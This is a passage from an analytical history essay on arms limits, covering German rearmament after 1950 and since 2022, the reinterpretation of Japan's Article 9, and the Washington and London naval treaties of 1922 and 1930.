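The split between Britain and France seems to have done the most lasting damage, since it affected the inspectors' voting rules, the Ruhr crisis and the naval agreement. Partly because France shared a border with Germany and Britain had the Channel, France cared most about the German army and Britain about the German navy. This is consistent with Jervis's account of Britain's and Austria's different tolerance for danger. Because their priorities differed, each country could give up the limits that mattered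 more to the other.

The Versailles limits still had a large effect while they lasted. When Hitler took office in January 1933, the army was not far above its permitted size, and Germany had no air force capable of fighting a major war. But the Allies had no plan for enforcing the limits after that or for replacing them with others that Germany would accept.

### How the victors came to rearm West Germany

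In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and dissolved its armed forces. At Potsdam that summer they agreed to disarm the country completely. The Western Allies allowed West Germany to form a government in 1949, but the new state had no army.

After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Western governments feared a similar attack in divided Germany, where the Soviet Union was already helping East Germany build a militarised police force. In September the United States proposed adding German divisions to the defence of Western Europe. The Western Allies wanted German soldiers because they had become more afraid of the Soviet Union, which the limits on West Germany did nothing to restrain.

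Six years after the liberation of Paris, the idea of a new German army alarmed many French people. In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a way to raise German troops without creating a German army. Under the Pleven Plan, German soldiers would have served in small units within larger multinational ones, as part of a European army under a European defence minister. West Germany would have had no defence ministry or general staff.

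France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg turned a modified version into a treaty for a European Defence Community, which they signed in May 1952. The French parliament rejected it in August 1954. Some deputies opposed any German rearmament, and others did not want to merge the French army into a supranational force. Britain had refused to join, so France worried that it would have to balance Germany alone. Joseph Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953 had also made the Soviet threat seem less urgent.

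The Allies found a replacement within two months. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the European continent. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, declared that his country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The Paris Agreements of October 1954 wrote these promises into a revised version of an existing alliance, renamed the Western European Union (WEU), and opened the way for West Germany to join NATO. The agreements took effect in May 1955, and West Germany began recruiting its new army, the Bundeswehr, later that year.

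### What replaced the ban

The new arrangement allowed West Germany a large army but made it hard for the country to use that army on its own. The planned force was twelve divisions and about 500,000 men, and the WEU capped the forces of its other continental members too. West Germany placed its combat forces under NATO's integrated command, which an American general led. The Western Allies also kept large forces in the country.

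West Germany alone accepted a list of production bans. Besides atomic, biological and chemical weapons, the list covered long-range missiles, strategic bombers, large warships and all but small submarines. A WEU agency checked compliance. The WEU's Council could change the list of conventional arms by a two-thirds majority if West Germany requested the change and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The Council raised the limits on ships and submarines in stages and then removed them. The last controls on conventional arms ended in 1986.

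These bans may have protected the victors' technological lead as well as the neighbours' security. UNIDIR's introduction to Dankward Gerhold's chapter on the WEU notes that victors can use such restrictions in this way.

Adenauer's declaration ruled out making nuclear weapons in West Germany, but not obtaining them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 his government explored joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended it. West Germany largely closed this gap by ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

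| | Limits of 1919 | Limits of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's role | The Allies drafted them without Germany | West Germany helped negotiate them |
| Other countries | The Allies held out the prospect of general disarmament | The WEU capped its other continental members' forces too |
| Easing the limits | The League's Council could revise some quotas but did not | The WEU's Council repeatedly eased the production bans |
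| German security | Germany got no protection in return | West Germany got NATO membership and allied troops |

### Losing the will to enforce and wanting the limits gone

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement was a case of release, since Britain allowed Germany submarines that it had helped to forbid. But Germany had already broken the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain got only a promise in return. In 1954 the Western Allies could still offer West Germany an end to the occupation, a place in NATO and protection from the Soviet Union. They used these offers to obtain new limits before West Germany had any divisions.

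Limits on other defeated countries also eroded when a victor wanted their armies. After the Korean War began, the Western powers revised Italy's 1947 peace treaty to allow a substantial build-up. UNIDIR's volume also attributes blatant violations of the limits on Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria to Moscow's preparations for war against Yugoslavia. By contrast, neutral Finland and Austria remained under some restrictions until around the end of the Cold War. The sample is small, but it suggests that whether an imposed limit lasts depends on how useful the restricted country's forces would be to those who can enforce it. Export controls on AI chips similarly depend on the government that imposes them, which can relax them when its priorities change.

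Unlike the Versailles limits, the 1954 limits allowed West Germany to help meet a new threat without acquiring the independent military power that its neighbours feared. German governments had reason to comply because the arrangement also gave them protection and a say in allied planning. France could tolerate German divisions because British and American troops were also in West Germany. When circumstances changed, West Germany could ask its allies to ease a particular production ban and leave the rest in place.

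It is hard to say how much of this success came from the design. West Germany was smaller than the Germany of 1919, had suffered a total defeat and bordered a much more powerful adversary. It also stayed a democracy, but that alone cannot explain the success, because the Weimar Republic, Germany's democratic government until 1933, carried out most of the secret evasion in the 1920s. West Germany never openly defied the Western Allies, so they never faced the choice that France and Britain faced in 1935. The case shows that a country can come to accept limits imposed on it, but it provides little evidence of what the Western Allies would have done if Adenauer's successors had wanted to abandon those limits.

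### The troop ceiling of 1990

German reunification reopened the question of how large a German army other countries would accept. The West German army had about 450,000 soldiers and the East German one about 100,000, according to the historian Tim Geiger. In July 1990 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev that a united Germany would reduce its forces to 370,000.

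The pledge appears in the treaty that settled the terms of reunification, usually called the Two Plus Four Treaty after its signatories, the two German states and the four wartime Allies. Unusually, Article 3 of the text, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991), quotes a statement West Germany had made at separate talks on conventional forces in Europe, and the four Allies only "take note" of it. The treaty has no procedure for inspecting German forces, no expiry date and no withdrawal clause.

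*Zur Personalstärke der deutschen Streitkräfte im Lichte des Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrags* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), examines whether the ceiling is legally binding. The pledge's importance to reunification and Kohl's direct negotiation of it with Gorbachev suggest that it is. But the German government described it in 1991 as a political declaration, and Robert Zoellick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in September 1990 that it was "politically binding, not a legally binding statement".

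The pledge was linked to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited heavy weapons. Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and Germany suspended it in April 2024. The research service thinks Germany's suspension probably covered the 370,000 pledge too, even if the pledge had been legally binding, because Article 3 only repeats a statement attached to the CFE Treaty. On that reading, the ceiling could come back into force if Germany resumed the treaty. Zoellick, however, told the Senate that the commitment would stand even without a CFE agreement.

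Germany had tried to avoid being the only country with a limit on its troops. Its 1990 statement said that it expected others to accept limits in later talks, and in 1992 the CFE states did so in a politically binding agreement. The victors of 1919 had also raised the prospect of wider disarmament, but never delivered it. By 1992 the Cold War was over and most European governments wanted smaller armies anyway, which made such a promise much easier to keep.

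### Rearmament since 2022

The Bundeswehr shrank far below 370,000 after the Cold War, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. No treaty required either step. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the main restraints on German forces were Germany's own choices about spending and military service.

Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. Parliament amended the constitution to let the government borrow this money outside the "debt brake", which limits public borrowing. In March 2025 parliament also exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of national output from the debt brake. Justyna Gotkowska, in *„Najsilniejsza armia w Europie”?*, a 2026 report for the Polish research centre OSW, puts planned defence spending for 2026 at €124.6 billion by NATO's definition. She notes that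 loans finance much of the modernisation.

A new military service law took effect in January 2026. Men turning 18 must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and from mid-2027 they must also have a medical examination. Service is still voluntary, but parliament could pass another law to draft men if too few volunteer. By early October 2026 the Bundeswehr had more than 190,000 soldiers, exceeding the law's growth targets for the first time, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr hat Anfang Oktober über 190.000 Soldatinnen und Soldaten gezählt* (2026). The target for 2035 is 260,000 active soldiers.

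| | Soldiers | Share of the 1990 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1990 | 370,000 | 100% |
| Active soldiers, October 2026 | over 190,000 | 51% |
| Target for active soldiers, 2035 | 260,000 | 70% |
| Planned wartime strength, with reserves | 460,000 | 124% |

The last figure comes from the Bundeswehr's *Strategie Reserve*, which calls for at least 200,000 reservists by 2033. That target does not breach the 1990 pledge if the pledge covers only active soldiers in peacetime, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude. The German government used that definition in 1991. In the 1990s, Germany also planned to be able to expand its forces to 680,000 soldiers in wartime.

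The distinction could become less clear. Reservists count as serving soldiers while on duty, and the government now wants the power to call them up without their consent, under a bill described in *Reservistendienst in der Bundeswehr soll neu geregelt werden* (Hausding, 2026). With 260,000 active soldiers, Germany would have to call up more than 110,000 reservists at once to pass 370,000. That is unlikely in peacetime but quite possible in a crisis, when other governments would have the least interest in arguing over the definition.

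Germany's allies have mostly encouraged the build-up, much as the Western powers did after 1950, and nobody in NATO is pressing Germany to reaffirm the troop ceiling. Some unease remains. Gotkowska recommends that Poland cooperate closely with Germany while using its ties with other allies to balance Germany's growing power.

### The renunciation of nuclear weapons

The promise not to make nuclear weapons has lasted much longer than the limits on conventional arms. The 1990 treaty extended it to "manufacture and possession of and control over" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Germany does take part in NATO's nuclear sharing, under which German aircraft could carry American bombs in wartime, but the bombs remain under American control. They stayed in Germany after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces removed American missiles.

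Nuclear sharing gives Germany some of the protection that its own bomb might, so its renunciation of nuclear weapons depends partly on whether Germans believe the United States would defend them. Doubts about this grew after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor that year, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection for Europe, and has since discussed it with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Merz presents European deterrence as an addition to American protection and says Germany will respect its treaty obligations. Some German commentators want the country to consider having its own nuclear weapons.

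French nuclear weapons in western Germany would not necessarily violate the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990 if France kept control of them, as the United States does with its bombs there. The treaty does forbid stationing foreign nuclear weapons in the former East Germany. A German bomb would break Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons. Germany could withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but the Two Plus Four Treaty has no withdrawal clause. A government determined to build a bomb might argue that Article 3 only restated existing obligations, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages provide some support for this reading. The other signatories could answer that Germany made the promise as a condition of reunification.

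## Japan and Article 9 of its constitution

The Allies disarmed Japan as completely as Germany in 1945, but they put the lasting limit on Japan's military in the country's own constitution. American occupation officials directed its drafting, and it took effect in May 1947. Three years later the United States wanted Japan to rearm. If the limit had been in a peace treaty, the victors could have relaxed it themselves, as they did for Italy. Once the occupation ended in 1952, only the Japanese could change the text of Article 9, and they never have.

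### The text and the amendment rule

Article 9 has two paragraphs. In the first, the Japanese people renounce war and "the threat or use of force as means of settling international disputes". Chijiwa, in *The Constitution and National Defense*, finds little unusual in this paragraph, because international law already prohibits wars of invasion. The second paragraph sets Japan apart by forbidding it ever to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential".

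While the Diet, Japan's parliament, was considering the draft, a member named Hitoshi Ashida added an opening phrase to each paragraph. The second paragraph, which bans military forces, now begins "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph". Black (2024), in *Constitutional Reinterpretation under Prime Minister Abe*, thinks Ashida's intention is unclear, but the additions let later governments argue that the article allowed some armed forces.

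Under Article 96, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house of the Diet and then a majority in a national referendum. The constitution has never been amended.

### A police force with tanks

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States sent troops from its garrison in Japan to Korea. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, ordered the Japanese government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men to replace them. Its stated purpose was to keep order at home, though Washington also worried that a weak Japan would be exposed to communist expansion. The government described the reserve as an extension of the police, although it had tanks, artillery and flamethrowers.

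That description was harder to defend after July 1954, when the government reorganised the reserve as the Self-Defense Forces. Washington and Japanese conservatives wanted rearmament, but memories of the war were too fresh for any government to win a vote on Article 9. Instead, in December 1954, the cabinet of Ichiro Hatoyama interpreted the article to mean that Japan had renounced war but kept the right to defend itself, and could therefore maintain the minimum force necessary for self-defence. "War potential" now meant anything above that minimum.

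As Chijiwa explains, governments defined the minimum needed for self-defence mainly by examples of what would exceed it, and never put a number on it. The examples included fighting abroad for any purpose other than Japan's own defence, collective self-defence (using force to help another country when Japan itself is not under attack), and weapons they considered offensive, such as intercontinental missiles and strategic bombers. The Self-Defense Forces did not count as war potential partly because Japan promised not to send them to fight overseas, so limits on their use helped to justify having them.

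The promise was easy for Japan to keep during the Cold War. Under their security treaty, the United States protected Japan in exchange for bases, so Japan seldom needed to send forces to fight elsewhere.

### The Cabinet Legislation Bureau

The courts mostly stayed out of the debate over Article 9. In the Sunagawa case of 1959, the Supreme Court held that American forces in Japan were not Japanese war potential, because Japan did not control them. It left politicians to decide whether Japan could have its own forces.

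In practice, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau interpreted Article 9. The bureau, which dates from 1885, consists of 26 legal experts drawn from the ministries, and its main task is to keep the government's legal interpretations consistent. A government that wanted its forces to do more had to show that its plan was consistent with what earlier governments had told the Diet. In May 1981, as the Soviet threat in East Asia grew, Prime Minister Zenko Suzuki committed the navy to protecting sea lanes up to 1,000 nautical miles from Japan. That same month, his government repeated that collective self-defence was unconstitutional.

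The bureau had great authority but little independence, because the cabinet chooses its head. Liff (2018), in *Japan's Security Policy in the "Abe Era"*, recounts that politicians in the 1950s pressed it to declare the Self-Defense Forces constitutional, and later to say the same of nuclear weapons held for self-defence. Politicians from different parties resented the bureau. Naoto Kan, who became prime minister in 2010 for the centre-left Democratic Party, had argued that it was unconstitutional for a government office to be the constitution's highest interpreter.

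### Peacekeepers after the Gulf War

The next large step followed Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which did not threaten Japanese territory. Japan gave about $13 billion to the American-led coalition but sent no troops to the war. Critics called this chequebook diplomacy, and Kuwait left Japan out of its public thanks, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Journey of Japan's Defence Transformation* (2026). Japanese leaders were humiliated and began to worry that the United States might abandon an ally that contributed only money.

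A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), led by Ichiro Ozawa, argued that Article 9 prohibited only wars of aggression, so Japan could use force in United Nations operations. The government preferred a narrower argument that left the 1954 interpretation unchanged. Atsuo Kudo, head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, told the Diet in April 1992 that taking part in peacekeeping would not amount to a use of force by Japan.

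A law passed that June let the Self-Defense Forces join UN peacekeeping missions, but they could fire only to protect themselves and people under their control. They also could not support other countries' troops so closely that Japan would become legally involved in the fighting, which officials called "integration". Later governments kept to that limit when they sent ships to refuel coalition vessels in the Indian Ocean and troops to help with reconstruction in Iraq. Each deployment went further from home, and each time the government argued that it did not involve the use of force.

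### The 2014 decision on collective self-defence

By the time Shinzo Abe returned as prime minister in December 2012, North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and Chinese ships were challenging Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea. Under the existing interpretation of Article 9, Japan could not counterattack if only American forces near Japan were attacked, or shoot down a missile headed for the United States.

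In 2013 Abe appointed a new head of the bureau that interprets the constitution. He passed over the deputy head, who would normally have been promoted, and chose an outsider from the foreign ministry who reportedly shared his views. On 1 July 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the constitution to allow collective self-defence, citing the shifting balance of power, the spread of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism.

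The cabinet based its case for collective self-defence on a 1972 government statement that had ruled it out. That statement allowed force only when an armed attack fundamentally endangered people's lives and liberty. The cabinet reasoned that an attack on another country could endanger the Japanese people in the same way. Hughes (2017), in *Japan's Strategic Trajectory and Collective Self-Defense*, calls this an "extraordinary volte face".

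The new boundary has three conditions. The attack on the other country must threaten Japan's survival, there must be no other appropriate way to respond, and Japan must use the minimum force necessary. Komeito, the LDP's more cautious coalition partner, insisted on tighter wording, which requires the other country to have a close relationship with Japan and the attack to pose a "clear danger", where the draft had required only a fear of one. Abe also rejected his advisers' proposal to let Japan fight in wars authorised by the UN.

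The Diet turned the cabinet's decision into law in September 2015, after more than 200 hours of debate and Japan's largest street protests since 1970. The cabinet had ended a sixty-year ban without the two-thirds vote and referendum that a constitutional amendment requires.

### Strike missiles and 2 per cent

In December 2022 Fumio Kishida's cabinet adopted three security documents. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, Chinese missiles had landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone during exercises around Taiwan, and North Korea was testing missiles at a record rate. The documents described China as Japan's greatest strategic challenge. They raised the target for defence spending from about 1 per cent of national output to 2 per cent by the 2027 financial year, and allocated 43 trillion yen over five years. They committed Japan to acquiring "counterstrike" missiles that could hit launch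 sites in enemy territory.

The missiles changed Japan's military capability much more than anything in the 2015 laws, yet they required no new interpretation of Article 9. Japanese governments had held since 1956 that hitting enemy missile bases could be legitimate self-defence, but had chosen not to acquire the means. For 66 years, one of the best-known restraints on Japan's forces was therefore a policy that a cabinet could change.

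### Radical break or evolution

Scholars disagree about how much Abe's reforms changed. Hughes sees them as a radical break whose effects would take time to appear. He finds the three conditions too vague to restrain a government in a crisis. The cabinet makes an "overall judgment" about whether Japan's survival is at stake, and Abe suggested that an interruption of oil supplies through the Strait of Hormuz might qualify. The minimum-force condition was already the rule in 1972, and all countries claim to observe it.

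His argument is most persuasive on the alliance with the United States. Before 2014, Japan could refuse an American request for combat troops by saying that its constitution did not allow it to send them. Now it would have to admit that it could help but did not want to, which is much harder to tell the country that protects it.

Liff considers the same reforms evolutionary. Many continued the work of earlier governments, and opposition politicians had supported some of the ideas. He also notes that in 2018 Article 9 was still intact, Japan still had no strategic bombers or intercontinental missiles, and the defence budget was about the same in yen as in 1997. No member of the Self-Defense Forces had died in combat since 1954. When security deteriorated in South Sudan, Abe brought Japan's peacekeepers home, and they had not used their new authority to rescue other countries' personnel.

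Hughes and Liff disagree partly because Hughes looks mainly at what the law now permits, while Liff gives more weight to what the government had done. Events since then have undercut Liff's list: Japan has doubled its military budget as a share of output, opted for strike missiles, and allowed arms exports that it used to forbid. But Liff forecast gradual change only if there was no major external or domestic upheaval, and the war in Ukraine was arguably one. The changes of 2022 don't quite vindicate Hughes either, because they rest on Japan's right to defend itself and would have been legal without the 2014 decision.

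The stronger support for Hughes came in late 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a war over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is the first of the three conditions. China responded with economic pressure and travel warnings. Takaichi's statement confirms how much the first condition leaves to the judgment of the government in office, though it does not establish that Japan would fight.

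### Limits with a weaker legal basis

Japanese governments also adopted limits that Article 9 did not require. A later cabinet could drop most of them without consulting voters, so they are a rough test of whether limits with a weaker legal basis erode faster.

| Limit | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending of no more than 1% of national output | Cabinet decision, 1976 | The cabinet scrapped it in 1986, but spending stayed near 1% until 2022 |
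| Ban on arms exports | Government policy, 1976 | Abe loosened it in 2014, and Takaichi's cabinet allowed lethal exports in principle in April 2026 |
| No possession or production of nuclear weapons | Prime minister's statement in 1967, adopted by the Diet in 1971 | Japan has kept to it |
| No nuclear weapons brought into Japan | The same statement and Diet vote | Governments secretly let American ships carry them through Japan, and admitted it in 2010 |

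The formal ceiling on defence spending lasted ten years, but keeping to it remained customary for more than three decades afterwards. Black credits public opinion and criticism from neighbouring countries with holding spending down. The ceiling also gave Japanese leaders a reason to refuse American demands that they spend more. Once a government decided to abandon the custom, it moved quickly. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike in security documents revision* (2026) reported that Takaichi's government reached the 2 per cent target in the 2025 financial year, two years early.

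Japan's ban on arms exports eroded in stages. In the 1980s the Cabinet Legislation Bureau accepted exports to the United States. After Japan removed a legal limit on these exports in 2014, it signed technology agreements with several countries, but by 2018 it still had not sold a major weapons platform abroad.

Japan's nuclear policy banned both building nuclear weapons and bringing them into the country. Japan has never built one, even though its governments have maintained since the 1950s that the constitution would allow a "defensive" one. It had other reasons not to, including American nuclear protection and its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban on bringing the weapons in conflicted with what the American navy wanted, so governments broke it from the outset and hid this from voters.

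These few cases suggest that a limit's legal basis is a poor guide to when it will start to erode, but probably matters more for how the erosion then proceeds. Abe needed a new legal argument, a compromise with Komeito and a summer of parliamentary conflict to win a conditional right of collective self-defence. Kishida's cabinet committed Japan to doubling the defence budget without facing any comparable legal obstacle.

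### The position in December 2026

Prime Minister Takaichi has more votes for amending Article 9 than any of her recent predecessors. In October 2025 the LDP formed a coalition with the Japan Innovation Party, and the two agreed to set up a council to draft an amendment. In February 2026 the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house by itself (Sakaiya 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by her party's next convention, in February 2027.

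Even so, the effort to amend Article 9 has stalled. The coalition has no majority in the upper house, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). Ryall (2026), in *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises*, counted more than two-thirds of upper-house members as allies in favour of amendment. Both can be true because some of those members are outside the coalition. Favouring an amendment in general is also easier than agreeing on its wording, and the coalition parties themselves disagree. The LDP would keep Article 9 and add a clause that mentions the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the second paragraph and provide for a national defence force. Voters broadly support the military build-up but are much less interested in changing the constitution.

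The government can do much without them. It plans to revise the three security documents by the end of the year, and as of 5 December it was considering spending up to 70 trillion yen on defence over the five years from 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026). That would be 63 per cent more than the current plan, though some of the increase would only offset inflation and a weaker yen.

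The coalition is also discussing where to put long-range missiles. The LDP wants an early study of submarines that could launch them, and the Japan Innovation Party insists that the submarines be nuclear-powered, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026). Such submarines would test the already weakened rule against offensive weapons.

The government is considering letting nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency while officially keeping all three non-nuclear principles. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, a foreign minister from the Democratic Party. In 2010 he told the Diet that if Japan's security ever depended on a port call by an American ship with nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to make the decision and then answer to the public.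 Writing his remark into national strategy would give future governments standing permission for something he described only as a decision they might face in extreme circumstances.

The government may also remove a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its arms export rules, along with a promise not to become a military power that threatens others. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported this in *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. Deleting the reference would not by itself allow nuclear weapons into Japan, and even some members of the ruling party doubt that the change is wise.

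### Threat, alliance and party politics

Abe's career offers some of the best evidence that threat mattered. In his first term, in 2006 and 2007, he wanted to lift the ban on collective self-defence but failed. He succeeded in his second term with much the same agenda. By then, China had become a far more visible danger. China's official defence budget was roughly equal to Japan's in 2007 and nearly four times as large by 2017, and Chinese government ships entered the waters around the Senkakus more than 600 times in the five years from late 2012. The comparison is imperfect because Abe also had a more stable government the second time and had learned from his mistakes.

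American pressure explains the direction of change better than its timing. Washington has wanted Japan to do more militarily since 1950, and for most of that time Japanese leaders used Article 9 to refuse, as when they sent no troops to Vietnam. During the Cold War, their greater fear was that the alliance would drag Japan into an American war. As China grew stronger, they worried more that the United States would leave them to face it alone, and using Article 9 as an excuse became a liability.

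Japan still does not automatically meet American demands on defence spending. The Trump administration wants allies to spend 3.5 per cent of national output on defence, but Japan's finance ministry has proposed less than 2 per cent, according to Jiji Press's *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026).

Party politics has decided how far each change went. In 1994 the Socialists, who had long opposed the Self-Defense Forces, accepted that they were constitutional in order to share power with the LDP, and organised resistance weakened. Komeito then restrained the LDP from inside the government, narrowing the 2014 decision and negotiating over the strike missiles in 2022. A government source told *Asahi Shimbun* that the cautious preamble to the export rules dates from the coalition with Komeito. In October 2025, without any sudden change in the threat from China, the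 Japan Innovation Party took Komeito's place as the LDP's coalition partner. It wants to go faster than the LDP.

### What a hard-to-amend text preserved

Taken literally, Article 9 failed within seven years, since Japan had land, sea and air forces by 1954. The amendment rule affected only how this happened, by leading governments to reinterpret the article rather than amend it. That made the change less democratic, because Japanese voters have never had a referendum on whether their country should have armed forces, and the crucial interpretations came from cabinets and from lawyers whom a prime minister could replace.

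Article 9 still slowed the growth of Japan's forces and shaped what they could do. Because governments could not delete its second paragraph, they had to keep arguing that the forces were the minimum necessary, and each new argument had to be consistent with the last. Chijiwa attributes the strict conditions on collective self-defence to this need for consistency. If the article had been easy to amend, governments might have removed all limits on the army at the height of the Cold War, or they might equally have adopted a clear, modest limit that later governments would have found harder to stretch.

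Reinterpretation also helps preserve the text of Article 9, because it leaves governments with less reason to amend it. The LDP's proposed clause would mostly confirm what the Self-Defense Forces already are, and Chijiwa warns that losing the referendum would damage the forces' legitimacy. The Japan Innovation Party's version would matter much more because it would delete the second paragraph. A future government that wanted bombers or a larger army would then no longer have to explain why they were not war potential.

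## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922, long before Article 9, Japan agreed to limit its navy by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with the United States, the British Empire, France and Italy. Japan had not been defeated, and it helped negotiate the terms. The treaty limited its battle fleet until the end of 1936. Japan then left, although its leaders had once judged that it would lose badly in an unlimited naval arms race.

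### The terms

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Its text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limited each navy's total tonnage of these ships and set a separate limit for its aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
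| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three totals give the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is best known. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. The parties had to scrap many existing and half-built ships, and with a few exceptions they could not start new ones for ten years.

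Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa (Taiwan) or several smaller island groups. Hawaii was exempt. So was Singapore, because it lies west of the treaty's boundary at 110 degrees east.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it on that date by giving notice two years earlier; otherwise, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five. A party that thought changed circumstances had affected its naval security could also call a conference, but the others had to agree to any amendment.

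### Why three rivals accepted

All three main powers wanted to save money. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, notes that the navy took the largest part of Japan's budget and was the largest single expense in America's. The United States could have afforded a naval race, but President Warren Harding had other reasons to avoid one. Senator William Borah was winning popular support for a disarmament conference, and Harding wanted to take the lead. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he planned to coax the other powers at first and threaten them with a race if they refused. His government also wanted to end the alliance that Britain and Japan had formed in 1902.

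Britain came out of the First World War short of money and facing revolts in its empire, while the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers. Accepting equality with the American navy meant giving up British supremacy at sea, which Britain was likely to lose anyway. Britain's alliance with Japan was due for renewal, and keeping it would have damaged relations with Washington. Britain and Japan replaced it with a looser agreement that included the United States and France.

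Japan's decision was the hardest, because its navy had long held that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength. Sadao Asada explains the reasoning in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger if Japan had 70 per cent of its strength, but 67 per cent stronger if Japan had 60 per cent, so the planners believed the difference would decide whether Japan won or lost.

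Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, was also its navy minister and had drawn up its plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. By 1919 he was telling the Diet that Japan could not keep up with the United States even if it tried. An unlimited race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60 per cent of the American fleet, so the treaty limited the United States more than it limited Japan. Kato also thought American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than a few percentage points of tonnage. He accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze on fortifications, which would leave an American fleet without a strong base near Japan.

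Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato, the delegation's chief naval expert, started from the same American industrial strength as Tomosaburo Kato, who was no relation, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could manage with a small fleet in peacetime because its factories could turn to building warships once a war began. Japan would have to win early with the ships it had when the war began, so it needed more of them. His argument made sense for a country that expected to fight the United States, but Tomosaburo Kato's overriding aim was to avoid that war.

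Kanji Kato cabled his objections to Tokyo behind the navy minister's back, but the minister prevailed because he had already secured the support of the government and of Japan's most revered admiral. Fanning adds that the prime minister, Kei Hara, had hoped a naval agreement would strengthen civilian control over the armed forces, especially the army.

### The race in heavy cruisers

The treaty counted any warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. It set no limit on how many ships a navy could build just below those thresholds. Navies began building "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the classic example of a limit displacing competition to weapons it leaves uncapped.

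Each navy had its own reason for wanting such cruisers. The head of the American navy asked for them in 1925, along with long-range submarines and more naval aircraft, to make up for the bases that the United States could not build. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan compensated for their inferiority in capital ships with types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Britain wanted a total of 70 cruisers and limits on their size.

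The treaty also pushed money and unfinished hulls towards aircraft carriers. The parties had capped carriers too, but had hardly begun to use their allowances. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) recounts how the United States completed two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Competition in carriers stayed within the rules and still helped to produce the ships that dominated the Pacific war.

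In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge tried to extend the battleship ratios to smaller ships at a conference in Geneva. France and Italy stayed away. The British and Americans disagreed over the number, size and guns of cruisers, while Japan wanted a better ratio than it had received in 1922. The conference failed. The cruiser race reduced the savings from the treaty but probably did not eliminate them, because a treaty cruiser was less than a third the size of the largest permitted battleship.

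### The London treaty of 1930

After the American stock market crash of 1929, governments were keener to cut naval spending. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed most of the gap in the Washington rules by capping the tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines (text in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy did not accept these caps. The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build the replacements that the Washington treaty had let them start in 1927 and 1929.

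| | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
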